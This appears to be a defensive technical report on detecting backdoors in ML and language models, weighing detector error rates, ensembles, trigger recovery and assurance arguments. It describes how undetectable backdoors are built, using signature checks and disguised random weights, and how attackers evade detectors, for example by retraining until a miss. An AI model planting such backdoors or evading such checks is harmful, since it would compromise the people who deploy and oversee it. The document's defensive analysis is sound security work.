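*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that no efficient detector can find certain backdoors, however much detectors improve. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proofs assume that certain problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

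One backdoor construction uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, so that the model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature. This defeats any detector that only queries the model, but someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

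Another construction defeats even detectors that read the weights. It applies to simple two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker generates the first layer with a process whose output looks random but contains a hidden structure. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving one of the hard problems. The attacker can otherwise follow the agreed training procedure exactly, so an inspector who verified every training step would find nothing wrong.

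In both cases, only someone with the secret key can find the trigger, and they can turn almost any input into a triggered one with a small change. But anyone who finds a natural trojan can use it.

If these trojaned models are undetectable, an efficient detector must flag them at almost the same rate as clean ones. The likelihood ratios for a flag and for a pass are then both practically 1, so the scan leaves the prior almost unchanged, whatever the detector's benchmark score.

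Even a small share of undetectable trojans limits what a scan can do. If a government wants a clean scan to lower its estimated probability of a trojan from 10% to 0.1%, the scan can miss at most about 0.9% of trojans. If 1% of the trojans the government might face were undetectable, the miss rate would be at least 1%, which is slightly too high.

The attacker has to choose the random numbers used in training or write the weights directly. A vendor or anyone who uploads a model can do this, so the assumption fits the company's downloaded model quite well, but it doesn't fit someone who poisons web pages and hopes that a developer trains on them.

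The constructions also cover only certain kinds of network, although the range is growing. In two 2026 follow-ups summarised by Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues extended undetectability to pre-trained image models, including vision transformers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa showed that one class of deep networks can contain trojans that even a detector with unlimited computing power couldn't find by examining the weights. All known real attacks are much simpler, so an undetectable trojan is probably very unlikely in a random upload and more likely if the attacker is a state.

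### Flagging the input instead of the model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, take the impossibility of scanning models as their starting point and study an easier task. The defender sees the model together with one particular input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They treat this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original yes-or-no function and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
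2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a trojaned function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the trojaned function with its trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it freely, the original and trojaned functions could swap roles and no defender could tell which was which.

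With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then takes a majority vote of their answers to the suspicious input. The samples rarely include an input on which the trojan changes the answer, so most of the new functions give the answer the model would give without the trojan. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the input is probably a trigger.

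The proof bounds the defender's chance of failure at roughly 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers the trojan changes. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a trojan that changes one answer in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If the trojan changes one answer in 10,000, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

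Christiano and colleagues also show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the class has an efficient defence. For small decision trees, there is a defence that is faster than learning because it only checks how deep in the tree the input ends up. But the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence under standard cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble the circuit thoroughly enough to hide the trigger.

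This doesn't give the company a value of β for its scan, because the defender in the game already has the suspicious input. But it means a trojan that no scan could find before deployment may still be detectable when somebody uses it.

### Trojans planted through training data

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who can only poison training data are in a weaker position. Suppose an attacker labels, say, 10,000 examples according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers, and ordinary training on them produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. The training procedure has then learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

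Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

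With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models followed the easy rule on 86 to 94% of new sequences, and the defender's reconstructions were right on 85 to 93%. On the hard rule, both figures were about 50%, which is chance level. The trojaned models had memorised most of the hard rule's training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

Three published attacks use triggers designed to escape particular detectors: a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender reconstructed these triggers about as accurately as the attacker planted them. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 86% and 84% for sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for the word pattern.

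The defender needs those labelled examples, but a company that has just downloaded a model has no triggered inputs. Kaneko tried to get around this by using PICCOLO, the trigger search for language classifiers, to propose likely triggers and then labelling them by the model's response. This worked for triggers made of one or two required strings and needed somewhat more examples for three to eight. With ten required strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. But the search looked for inputs that produce the planted reply, which a company scanning an unknown model doesn't know.

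Kaneko states that the proof covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a trojan exists, so it doesn't lower β for the company's scan. The proof does show that no cryptographic barrier protects the trigger, which removes one reason for giving up on poisoned models. After an incident, a company that had collected enough triggered inputs could work out the rule and block every input that follows it.

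The proof doesn't help much against someone who fine-tunes a model and uploads it. That person may well plant the trojan by poisoning, because that's easiest, but could also edit the weights.

### Keeping the detector secret

Attackers can't test their trojans against a secret detector, so secrecy seems to bring β₁ back towards β₀, but only while they can't see the detector's verdicts either. If a public repository scans uploads and displays the results, attackers can learn which trojans get through. A company that scans models privately and never explains its rejections reveals very little.

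If the company keeps the whole method secret, no outsider can check its error rates. The company would have to estimate α and β itself, training all the models this requires. One leak would also end the advantage of secrecy for good, perhaps without the company knowing.

The hardened meta-classifier has neither problem. Xu and colleagues published the method and its results under attack, and only the random numbers have to stay secret. In their tests on digit classifiers, training the 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours, but a defender only has to do that once. Changing the random numbers only requires training a new meta-classifier, which took about two minutes, so a company could do it for every batch of models.

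Suppose half of attackers are adaptive and the detector misses 20% of trojans from the other half (β₀). If adaptive attackers know everything and always get past the detector, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.63, and a 1% prior probability of a trojan falls to 0.63%. If the random numbers are secret and the detector misses 46% of adaptive attackers' trojans (β₁, the average from the hardened test), the ratio is 0.35 and the probability falls to 0.35%. If nobody adapted, it would fall to 0.21%. In this example, secrecy removes about two thirds of the increase in the remaining probability that adaptive attackers cause. It would remove less on the task where the AUC under attack was 0.76, and none against a provably undetectable trojan.

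Keeping a detector's random numbers secret works only if a trojan that evades the detector with one set of numbers doesn't usually evade it with another. Anyone relying on this secrecy should test that directly, by attacking one copy of the detector and scanning the resulting model with a second copy that uses different numbers.

### Scanning with a newer detector

An attacker must choose one version of a model before anyone can download it, and defenders can then study it for as long as they like. The Trojan Detection Challenge has the best evidence on how much this helps defenders. In its final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit classifiers and trojaned half of them with one of the three best evasive methods. Three existing detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60 on these models. Teams that built new detectors for the round reached AUCs of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.997.

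Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors gives no strong assurance of evading all possible ones, and the result supports them. But the competitors knew they were looking for one particular method, and the models were tiny. Training the old detectors on examples of the new trojans also wasn't enough, since Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier had such training in the earlier track and still performed at chance level. One of the two teams with a perfect score instead used a classifier that reads the network's weights directly.

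A new detector that uses new information is therefore more promising than an old one with updated settings. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker who anticipates retraining can still evade four detectors that judge models by their outputs.

This makes dates important for the company. If it recorded a fingerprint of the model file in March and researchers published a new detector in September, the attacker can't have tested that file against the new detector. Unless the attacker foresaw the approach, β for a pass in September should be close to β₀. If the detector was already public when the attacker released the model, β should come from the full formula, with a and β₁. The full formula also applies to any new version of the model that appears after September.

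The company also has to keep the file and continue scanning it, and a new detector can't undo anything the trojan did before that detector was available. Rescanning helps more if the company can wait a year before deploying the model.

### Raising the attacker's cost

If evasion were expensive, few attackers would bother, and a would be low. The simplest way to evade a detector is to train trojaned models until it misses one, which takes 1/β₀ models on average if the misses are independent. For a β₀ of 5%, that is 20 models. Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned a model for less than $100, so at that price 20 models would cost less than $2,000. For a β₀ of 0.1%, the attacker would need 1,000 models and up to $100,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not an intelligence service.

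The tests on adaptive attackers are less encouraging, because evasion had almost no drawback for the attacker beyond some extra computing. The attacks on Xu and colleagues' detector and on Khilar's left the trojans working and the models accurate. One version of Khilar's second attack destroyed the trojan in 4 of 8 models, but another version evaded the method equally well and destroyed none. Damage to the trojan or the model counts in a detector's favor only if the developers have looked hard for a less damaging attack. They should report how much the best attack lowers accuracy and attack success rate, since a detector that can be evaded only by ruining the trojan is nearly as good as one that can't be evaded.

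Defenders can also restrict what the attacker controls. The undetectable trojans that survive verified training depend on the attacker choosing the random numbers. A government that commissions a model could have the contractor hand over the data and code, then pick the random numbers itself and retrain the model. This is practical for a simple image classifier but takes far too much compute for a large language model.

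The contractor could still poison the data. Kaneko's proof covers poisoning through the labels, but not through training images that the contractor has optimised against a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no attack that achieves cryptographic hardness that way. Rerunning the training would rule out undetectable trojans in the random numbers. The government would still have to look for a poisoned-data trojan with an ordinary detector and estimate that detector's β₁.

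## Combining detectors and confirming a flagged model

A company that doubts one detector can run another. Passing both should be stronger evidence than passing one, but how much stronger depends on whether the detectors tend to miss the same trojans. If a detector flags the model, the company can also look for the trigger and test it.

### Two passes and two flags

Suppose two detectors each have a miss rate β of 20% and a false alarm rate α of 5%, and both pass the company's model. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. If the detectors err independently, the ratios multiply to 0.044, and a 1% prior probability of a trojan falls to 0.045%. If the second detector always repeats the first one's verdict, the combined ratio stays at 0.21 and the probability falls only to 0.21%.

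Independence here means that, among trojaned models, a miss by one detector does not make a miss by the other more likely, and that the same holds for false alarms among clean models. Two good detectors will agree on most models even if they are independent in this sense, because both are usually right.

If ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' verdicts among trojaned models, the share that both detectors miss is β² + ρβ(1−β). The same formula with α in place of β gives the share of clean models that both flag. The table uses the same ρ for trojaned and clean models.

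| ρ | Trojans missed by both | Ratio for two passes | 1% prior after two passes | Ratio for two flags | 1% prior after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.044 | 0.045% | 256 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.079 | 0.08% | 56 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.13 | 0.13% | 27 | 22% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.21 | 0.21% | 16 | 14% |

A company with a limit of 0.1% could accept the model after two passes only if ρ is below about 0.32. As ρ rises, two flags weaken as evidence even faster than two passes do. Independent detectors would both flag only 0.25% of clean models, so even a small overlap in their false alarms multiplies that share several times.

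Detectors often miss the same trojans because some models are hard for every detector. Suppose two detectors always miss topic triggers, which make up 10% of trojans, and independently miss 11% of the rest. Each has a β of about 20%, but together they miss 11% of trojans instead of the 4% expected if all their misses were independent. Adding more detectors that always miss topic triggers cannot bring the joint miss rate below 10%.

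Detectors that rely on different traces of a trojan should overlap less. Microsoft's trigger-extraction scanner relies on memorised poisoned examples, whereas the detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* relies on internal activations. The paper presents the two methods as orthogonal, and its detector found the Harry Potter trojan, which had left only weak signs of memorisation. This result comes from one model, so it shows that the methods can fail separately but not how often they do.

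### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, testers have to run both detectors on the same labelled models and count how often both miss a trojaned model and how often both flag a clean one. This takes many models. Among 50 trojaned models, two independent detectors, each with a β of 20%, would both miss about two. But at 95% confidence, two joint misses in 50 are also compatible with a joint miss rate of up to 12%, which is the rate a correlation of 0.5 would produce. Showing that the joint false-alarm rate is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 clean models with no joint false alarms.

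TrojAI has data of this kind because every team's detector scanned the same models. Reese and colleagues report correlations between the outputs of the better detectors in the first nine rounds. The average correlation in each round was between 0.68 and 0.87, and some pairs of outputs were almost identical.

These correlations mix clean and trojaned models, so they partly reflect detectors classifying the same models correctly. Two detectors that are each right on 90% of models and err independently would still have a correlation of 0.64. If the TrojAI detectors were about that accurate, the reported averages imply a correlation within each class of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. This estimate is crude and includes pairs of detectors submitted by the same team.

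The evidence that detectors make the same mistakes is more direct for clean models. Reese and colleagues took each team's best submission and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams got wrong. These made up 14% of clean models in the March 2021 round and between 1% and 14% in the other rounds up to the twelfth. If six teams each flagged 10% of clean models independently, only about 1.6% of clean models would be flagged by three or more teams.

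Half of the 36 difficult models in the March 2021 round came from just one of the 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews. In several rounds, the difficult models also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately perturbed inputs to make it more robust. But many models with the same settings were not difficult, and the pattern didn't appear in every round.

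### TrojAI's ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several detectors into one score. It can learn from labelled models how much weight to give each detector, so it doesn't have to assume that the detectors are independent. Reese and colleagues describe two studies that built ensembles from probabilities that TrojAI detectors had already produced.

The first study covered nine rounds and used every submission with a cross-entropy below 0.44 on the test models, or 5 to 20 detectors per round. It compared two ways of combining them. One was LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. The other compressed the detectors' outputs into fewer dimensions and fitted a support vector machine (SVM), which can be more complex. The table shows cross-entropy, where lower is better and 0.693 is the score for answering 0.5 every time.

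| Round | Task | Best single detector, test | Better ensemble, test | Best single detector, holdout | LASSO, holdout | SVM, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 0.303 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 0.324 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
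| 6 | Sentiment | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Named entities | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Mixed language tasks | 0.326 | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

An ensemble beat the best single detector on the test models in all nine rounds, but the ensembles had been trained on those same models. On the holdout models, an ensemble won in only five rounds, and two of the ensembles did worse than always predicting a probability of 0.5. Between the test and holdout models, cross-entropy changed by an average of 14% for the best single detector, compared with 51% for the LASSO ensemble and 60% for the SVM ensemble. Reese and colleagues suspect that the ensembles overfit, and that the problem was worse because the detectors share errors. They conclude that single detectors are currently more reliable.

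The second study was more encouraging. For rounds 3 and 6, it used random forests, which average many decision trees, and again trained them on the test models. On the holdout models of round 3, a forest that combined 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best forest limited to one team's detectors. In round 6, with seven detectors from two teams, the figures were 0.203 and 0.280.

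Mixing teams probably helped because one team's submissions are mostly variations on one method. The researchers also grouped detectors by how similarly they ranked the models, kept the best from each group and dropped those that contributed little. In round 3, five detectors chosen roughly this way scored 0.149 together, almost the same as all 17.

The forest also did much better than LASSO (0.343) or the SVM (0.337) on the same round 6 holdout models. Badly calibrated detectors may hurt a forest less than a regression, because a decision tree depends on how a detector ranks the models, while a regression adds up the detectors' probabilities. Nobody reports forest results for rounds 8 and 9, where the other ensembles did worst.

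Neither study reports an AUC. If the combined scores were calibrated and followed the equal-variance normal model, the round 3 improvement from 0.233 to 0.148 would correspond to a rise in AUC from about 0.967 to 0.987. At an α of 5%, the miss rate would fall from 17% to 7% and the likelihood ratio for a pass from 0.18 to 0.07. To get this gain, a company needs the outputs of several teams' detectors on a few hundred labelled models like its own, since the round 3 forest was trained on 288 models.

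### What a flag allows that a pass doesn't

When a detector flags a model, finding one working trigger can confirm the result. A pass supports the claim that no trigger exists, which nobody can check by trying inputs one at a time, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

A failed search for a trigger is also weaker evidence that a model is clean than it may seem. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 trojaned language models and tried to recover the planted triggers. Gradient-based searches failed, while ranking candidate tokens by attack success rate (ASR) worked wherever the trojan worked well. However, a defender can't compute an ASR without knowing which misbehaviour to count. No method reliably exposed every trojan. Trigger length also matters. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb"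 in some settings but did much worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

### Recovering a trigger and testing it

Khilar's weight-analysis method looks for triggers by scoring every token against clean fine-tunes of the same base model. It needs this comparison because the raw measurements mostly reflect the base model. For example, rankings of the whole vocabulary from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In one successful recovery, on a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method's top candidate was "ledger".

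It succeeded on all 14 ordinary trojaned models, which puts its recovery rate above 81% with 95% confidence if the models count as independent. But the models contain only six different trigger phrases, and six successes out of six would put the rate only above 61%. An attacker who knows the formula can push the trigger out of first place.

Naming a candidate trigger token doesn't raise the probability of a trojan much by itself. Khilar's method flags a model based on the highest score in the vocabulary, and the candidate is a token with a very high score, so the flag and the candidate are largely the same evidence. In one model whose trojan had stopped working, the method still ranked the trigger first.

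The new evidence comes from running the model. Khilar's trojaned models correctly name the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito, but agree with the user when the prompt starts with the trigger. An auditor who has the word "ledger" would try likely completions of the trigger phrase and look for a change in behaviour. Khilar expects this to take minutes, but the 14 of 14 result covers only naming a token, not completing the phrase or recognising the misbehaviour.

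A convincing test needs prompts that weren't used in the search, since a search can find a phrase that affects only the few prompts it used. Khilar measured each trojan on 96 prompts with the trigger and 96 without it. The auditor should also try other phrases of similar length, because a model that behaves oddly after any strange prefix doesn't have a specific trigger.

Another useful control is to run the same phrase through the original public model. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a score for unusual attention patterns that is low for a trigger. In one trojaned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the true trigger scored 0.395 and the lowest-scoring other candidate 1.43, while the same trigger tokens scored 1.74 in the original model. The trigger ranked first among 192 candidates in every suspect model. When the search had to start from random tokens, it never found the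 trigger, so the method can check a candidate but can't be relied on to supply one.

### Working triggers that nobody planted

Even a trigger that passes all these tests may be a natural trojan, a weakness that arises in normal training. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that such weaknesses are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. Passing the tests therefore shows that the model can be attacked, but not that anyone tampered with it.

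The difference can be large. In the earlier example, 10% of clean models have a natural trojan, and the detector flags 80% of those and 2% of other clean models, so about 82% of the clean models it flags have a natural trojan. Suppose the detector also flags 95% of trojaned models, and a follow-up search finds a working trigger in 80% of the flagged models that have one, natural or planted. With a 1% prior, a flag raises the probability of a planted trojan to 8.9%, and finding a working trigger raises it only to about 11%. The company would be nearly certain that the model has an exploitable trigger but would still think the trigger probably wasn't planted.

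To do better, the company needs evidence that differs between natural and planted triggers, and a trigger's strength can help. For TrojAI's September 2022 image classifiers, Reese and colleagues optimised patches on clean and trojaned models, matching the planted triggers in size and position. Excluding patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none had an ASR above 80%, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Larger patches worked well on both clean and trojaned models, so the comparison depends on keeping the patch small. NIST also selected its trojans for reliability, and a weak planted trigger would look natural on this test.

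In trojaned models, some optimised patches recovered the planted behaviour. Among patches with an attack success rate above 80% whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% sent images to the same wrong class as that trigger. The search did not target planted triggers, so this is a good sign for confirming trojans in small image models.

If an arbitrary phrase switches on one harmful behaviour in a language model but does nothing in the base model, that would be hard to explain as an accident. But the comparison with the base model only shows that the behaviour arrived with later training, and ordinary training data can also teach odd associations. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour in trojaned models. An auditor may therefore recover a phrase that the attacker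 never chose, and finding that variants of a phrase also work does not rule out a planted trigger.

### Screening in two stages

Trigger searches are usually slow, so it makes sense to run a fast detector on every model and search only the flagged ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are trojaned, the first detector has α and β of 5%, and the search finds a convincing trigger in 80% of flagged trojaned models and 1% of flagged clean ones.

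| Result | Trojaned models | Clean models | Probability of a trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first detector | 5 | 9,405 | 0.05% |
| Flagged, before the search | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Flagged, trigger found | 76 | 5 | 94% |
| Flagged, no trigger found | 19 | 490 | 3.7% |

The search runs on 590 models instead of 10,000. When it succeeds, it raises the probability that a flagged model is trojaned from 16% to 94%. That probability would be above 99% if the false confirmation rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, and 61% if the rate were 10% because natural trojans are common.

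A flagged model is still suspect after a failed search. The models in the last row are almost four times as likely to be trojaned as an unscanned model. A company that released them would let through 24 of the 100 trojans instead of 5.

*EX-RAY* (2021) gives measured rates for a different kind of second stage. It checks whether the trigger a scanner has reconstructed for an image classifier consists of the same features that normally separate the two classes involved. If so, it treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms from a scanner called ABS, but with up to 30% more missed trojans. In the worst case, if that means losing 30% of the trojans ABS had caught, the test keeps 70% of the correct flags and 22% of the false ones. For a flagged model with a 16% chance of being trojaned, that chance then rises only to 38% if the test upholds the flag, and falls to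 7% if it doesn't.

The first threshold should be looser than it would be for a detector used alone, because the second stage can correct false alarms but doesn't test the models that passed the first. Under the equal-variance normal model, the first detector has an AUC of 0.99, and raising its α to 20% lowers its miss rate to 0.7%. A model that passes then has a 0.009% chance of being trojaned instead of 0.05%. However, the company has to search about 2,080 models instead of 590, and a model with a confirmed trigger has an 80% chance of being trojaned instead of 94%, because more clean models reach the search.

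Some individual detectors work in stages. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how BAIT, which looks for the planted reply, first generates short continuations to discard unpromising first tokens and then reconstructs full replies from the rest. If the first stage discards the planted reply's first token, the second stage can't reconstruct that reply.

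Testers have to measure the second stage's false confirmation rate on clean models that the first stage flagged, because those are the clean models most likely to have natural trojans. To show with 95% confidence that the second stage wrongly confirms fewer than 1% of them, testers need 299 flagged clean models with no false confirmations. With a first-stage α of 5%, they have to scan about 6,000 clean models to find that many.

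## A posterior for one model, worked through

Suppose the company wants a language model to answer customers' emails and look up their records. It chooses a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B that a stranger uploaded to a public repository, and scans the file once with Microsoft's trigger-extraction scanner. In tests, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trojaned to give a fixed reply and none of 13 clean models.

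The company can't settle on one prior, so it does the calculation with two. A prior of 0.1% matches the earlier provenance figures for a fine-tuned copy of a public model. A prior of 5% would suit a model that an attacker might have uploaded expecting this company or a similar one to download it.

### After a pass and after a flag

The scanner missed 5 of 41 trojaned models, so its measured miss rate β is 12.2%. Its measured false alarm rate α is zero. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.122/1. A 5% prior that the model is trojaned means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 0.122 gives odds of 0.0064, a 0.64% probability that the model is trojaned. The same calculation with the 0.1% prior gives 0.012%.

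These figures hold only if any trojan in the model is the kind that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. Suppose half of the plausible trojans always escape the scanner, because a topic triggers them or the attacker tested them against the scanner. The miss rate is then 0.5 × 12.2% + 0.5 × 100% = 56%, and a clean scan lowers the 5% prior only to 2.9%.

For a flag, with α at its 95% upper bound of 21% and the detection rate at the measured 88%, the ratio is 4.3.

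| Result and assumptions | Likelihood ratio | From a 0.1% prior | From a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, measured error rates | 0.12 | 0.012% | 0.64% |
| Pass, half of trojans always escape | 0.56 | 0.056% | 2.9% |
| Flag, α = 21% | 4.3 | 0.43% | 18% |
| Flag, α = 21%, half of trojans always escape | 2.1 | 0.21% | 10% |
| Flag, α = 1% | 88 | 8.1% | 82% |

The scanner's raw score would add little to the verdict. All five missed models scored close to zero, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught none of them and would have flagged the clean Llama-2 model that nearly reached the threshold.

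The company could also estimate the miss rate from only the 12 trojaned models that share its model's base, Llama-3.1-8B. The scanner missed two of those, or 17%, which raises the posterior from 0.64% to 0.87%. But with so few models, the upper bound on the miss rate is 44%, which would give a posterior of 2.3%. Pooling all 41 models seems better because the misses weren't concentrated in one family.

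### Which input matters most

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so the easiest way to compare the inputs is to vary each one across its plausible range and see by what factor the odds of a trojan change.

| Input | Range | Factor after a pass | Factor after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1% to 5% | 53 | 53 |
| Share of trojans that always escape | 0% to 50% | 4.6 | 2 |
| Miss rate on the tested kind of trojan | 12% to 24% | 2 | 1.2 |
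| False alarm rate | 1% to 21% | 1.2 | 21 |

The prior affects the posterior most, whether the detector passes or flags the model, and it is the input with the least supporting data. The next most important input is the share of trojans that always escape detection if the model passes, and the false alarm rate if it is flagged.

The company can bound the false alarm rate α by scanning clean models. If it scanned 299 clean fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B without a false alarm, it would have 95% confidence that α is below 1%, and a flag would then raise the probability of a trojan from the 5% prior to at least 82%. Testing more trojaned models like the 41 would do much less to make a pass informative. If half of all trojans escaped the scanner, the posterior after a pass would fall only from 2.9% to 2.6%, even if the scanner caught every trojan of the tested kind.

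The inputs also tend to move together, because a capable adversary raises both the prior and the escape share. The 5% prior probably belongs with the 56% miss rate, and the 0.1% prior with something nearer 12%. Before the scan, the odds of a trojan in the two cases differ by a factor of 53. After a pass, the probabilities are 2.9% and 0.012%, and the odds differ by a factor of about 240.

### The calculation as an assurance argument

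An assurance argument gives reasons to believe that a system has some property. The ISO/IEC 15026 standard, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), requires such an argument to be auditable and to state its evidence and assumptions explicitly. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method for building these arguments that adds a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. Without that search, people who want a system approved tend to notice only the evidence in its favour.

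*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an argument that an AI system can't help much with cyberattacks, and sorts defeaters into three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a working trigger in the company's model. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as the discovery of a trojan in one of the 13 "clean" models. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* supplied one for this scanner, because the model with the Harry Potter trigger hardly leaked anything about its trojan.

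The company's claim should itself contain a probability. No scan can support "the model is clean", but the company can defend "the probability of a trojan is at most 4%". Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecast, where the chance of sun is part of the forecast and the forecaster's reliability is a separate matter.

The claim also needs to be limited to the model's weights, because a weight scan is evidence only about them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates trojans in the weights from five other ways an AI agent can end up doing an attacker's work or exposing data. These include instructions hidden in the agent's stored memory, malicious plugins and ordinary malware in the package.

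Narrowing the claim can make the result look better than it is. Suppose the company claims only that the model has no trojan of the tested kind. If that kind accounts for half of the 5% prior, the probability that the model has such a trojan after a pass is 0.3%. The claim leaves out the 2.6% probability of a trojan of another kind, which would do a customer the same harm if it led to a stolen record.

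For a claim about any trojan in the weights, the argument could look like this.

| Step | What the company states | Basis | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | The scanned file is the one in use | Matching fingerprints | Somebody compresses the model or merges in an adapter after the scan |
| Prior | 5% chance of a trojan before the scan | Judgement about the uploader and the target | Someone finds a trojan in another of the uploader's models |
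| Detection rate | At least 76% for fixed triggers with fixed replies | 36 of 41 trojaned models | The scanner often misses trojans with new trigger phrases |
| False alarm rate | At most 21% | 0 of 13 clean models | The scanner flags several clean fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B |
| Resemblance | At least half of plausible trojans are like the tested ones | Judgement about what attackers want | Trojans discovered in real models mostly respond to topics |
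| Attacker | The uploader hadn't tested the file against this scanner | Upload before February 2026, when the method became public | The repository's history contains a later version of the file |

If every input takes its most pessimistic value, β is 62%, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.78, and the posterior is 3.9%. This is the basis for the claim of at most 4%.

The company can check part of the resemblance step itself by reading the text the model produced during the scan. If the 510 outputs contain nothing that looks like training examples, the scanner had little leaked training data in which to find a trigger, and a pass is much weaker evidence than the measured rates imply.

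Another way the scanner could miss a trojan is particularly relevant to this base model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered or partial versions of a trigger often still set off the trojan, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. They add that an attacker could train the model to ignore these inexact triggers. The scanner recovered the exact trigger on the Phi-4-mini models, but on the Llama-3.1-8B models the strings it recovered were on average only 65% similar to the real trigger. Detection on the Llama models may therefore depend more on inexact triggers also working.

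*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, underlying assumption and potential impact of each defeater, including those the developer dismissed, so that a reviewer can audit the dismissal. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't scheme effectively against their developers, holds that a developer can't accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unmitigated. To meet that standard, the company has to raise β to allow for the topic triggers or explicitly exclude them from the claim.

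The same review advises asking developers how confident they are in the main claim, or at least which parts they consider weakest. Here the weakest parts are the prior and the resemblance step, which both rest on judgement. If someone found a trojan in another of the uploader's models, the prior might reasonably rise to 50%, and a pass with a likelihood ratio of 0.78 would lower it only to 44%.

### An argument that cites only the AUC

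The company could have argued much more briefly that the scanner has a high AUC and the model passed, so the model is probably clean. Scoring the scanner's verdicts on the 41 trojaned and 13 clean models as 1 and 0, with ties counted as half, gives an AUC of 0.878 + 0.5 × 0.122 = 0.94.

A detector with the same AUC but equal-variance normal scores would miss about 29% of trojans at an α of 5%. A pass from that detector would lower the probability of a trojan from the 5% prior to 1.6%, compared with 0.64% for a pass from Microsoft's scanner at its measured rates. A company that deploys a model only when this probability is below 1% would reject the model in the first case and deploy it in the second, although the short argument would be the same in both.

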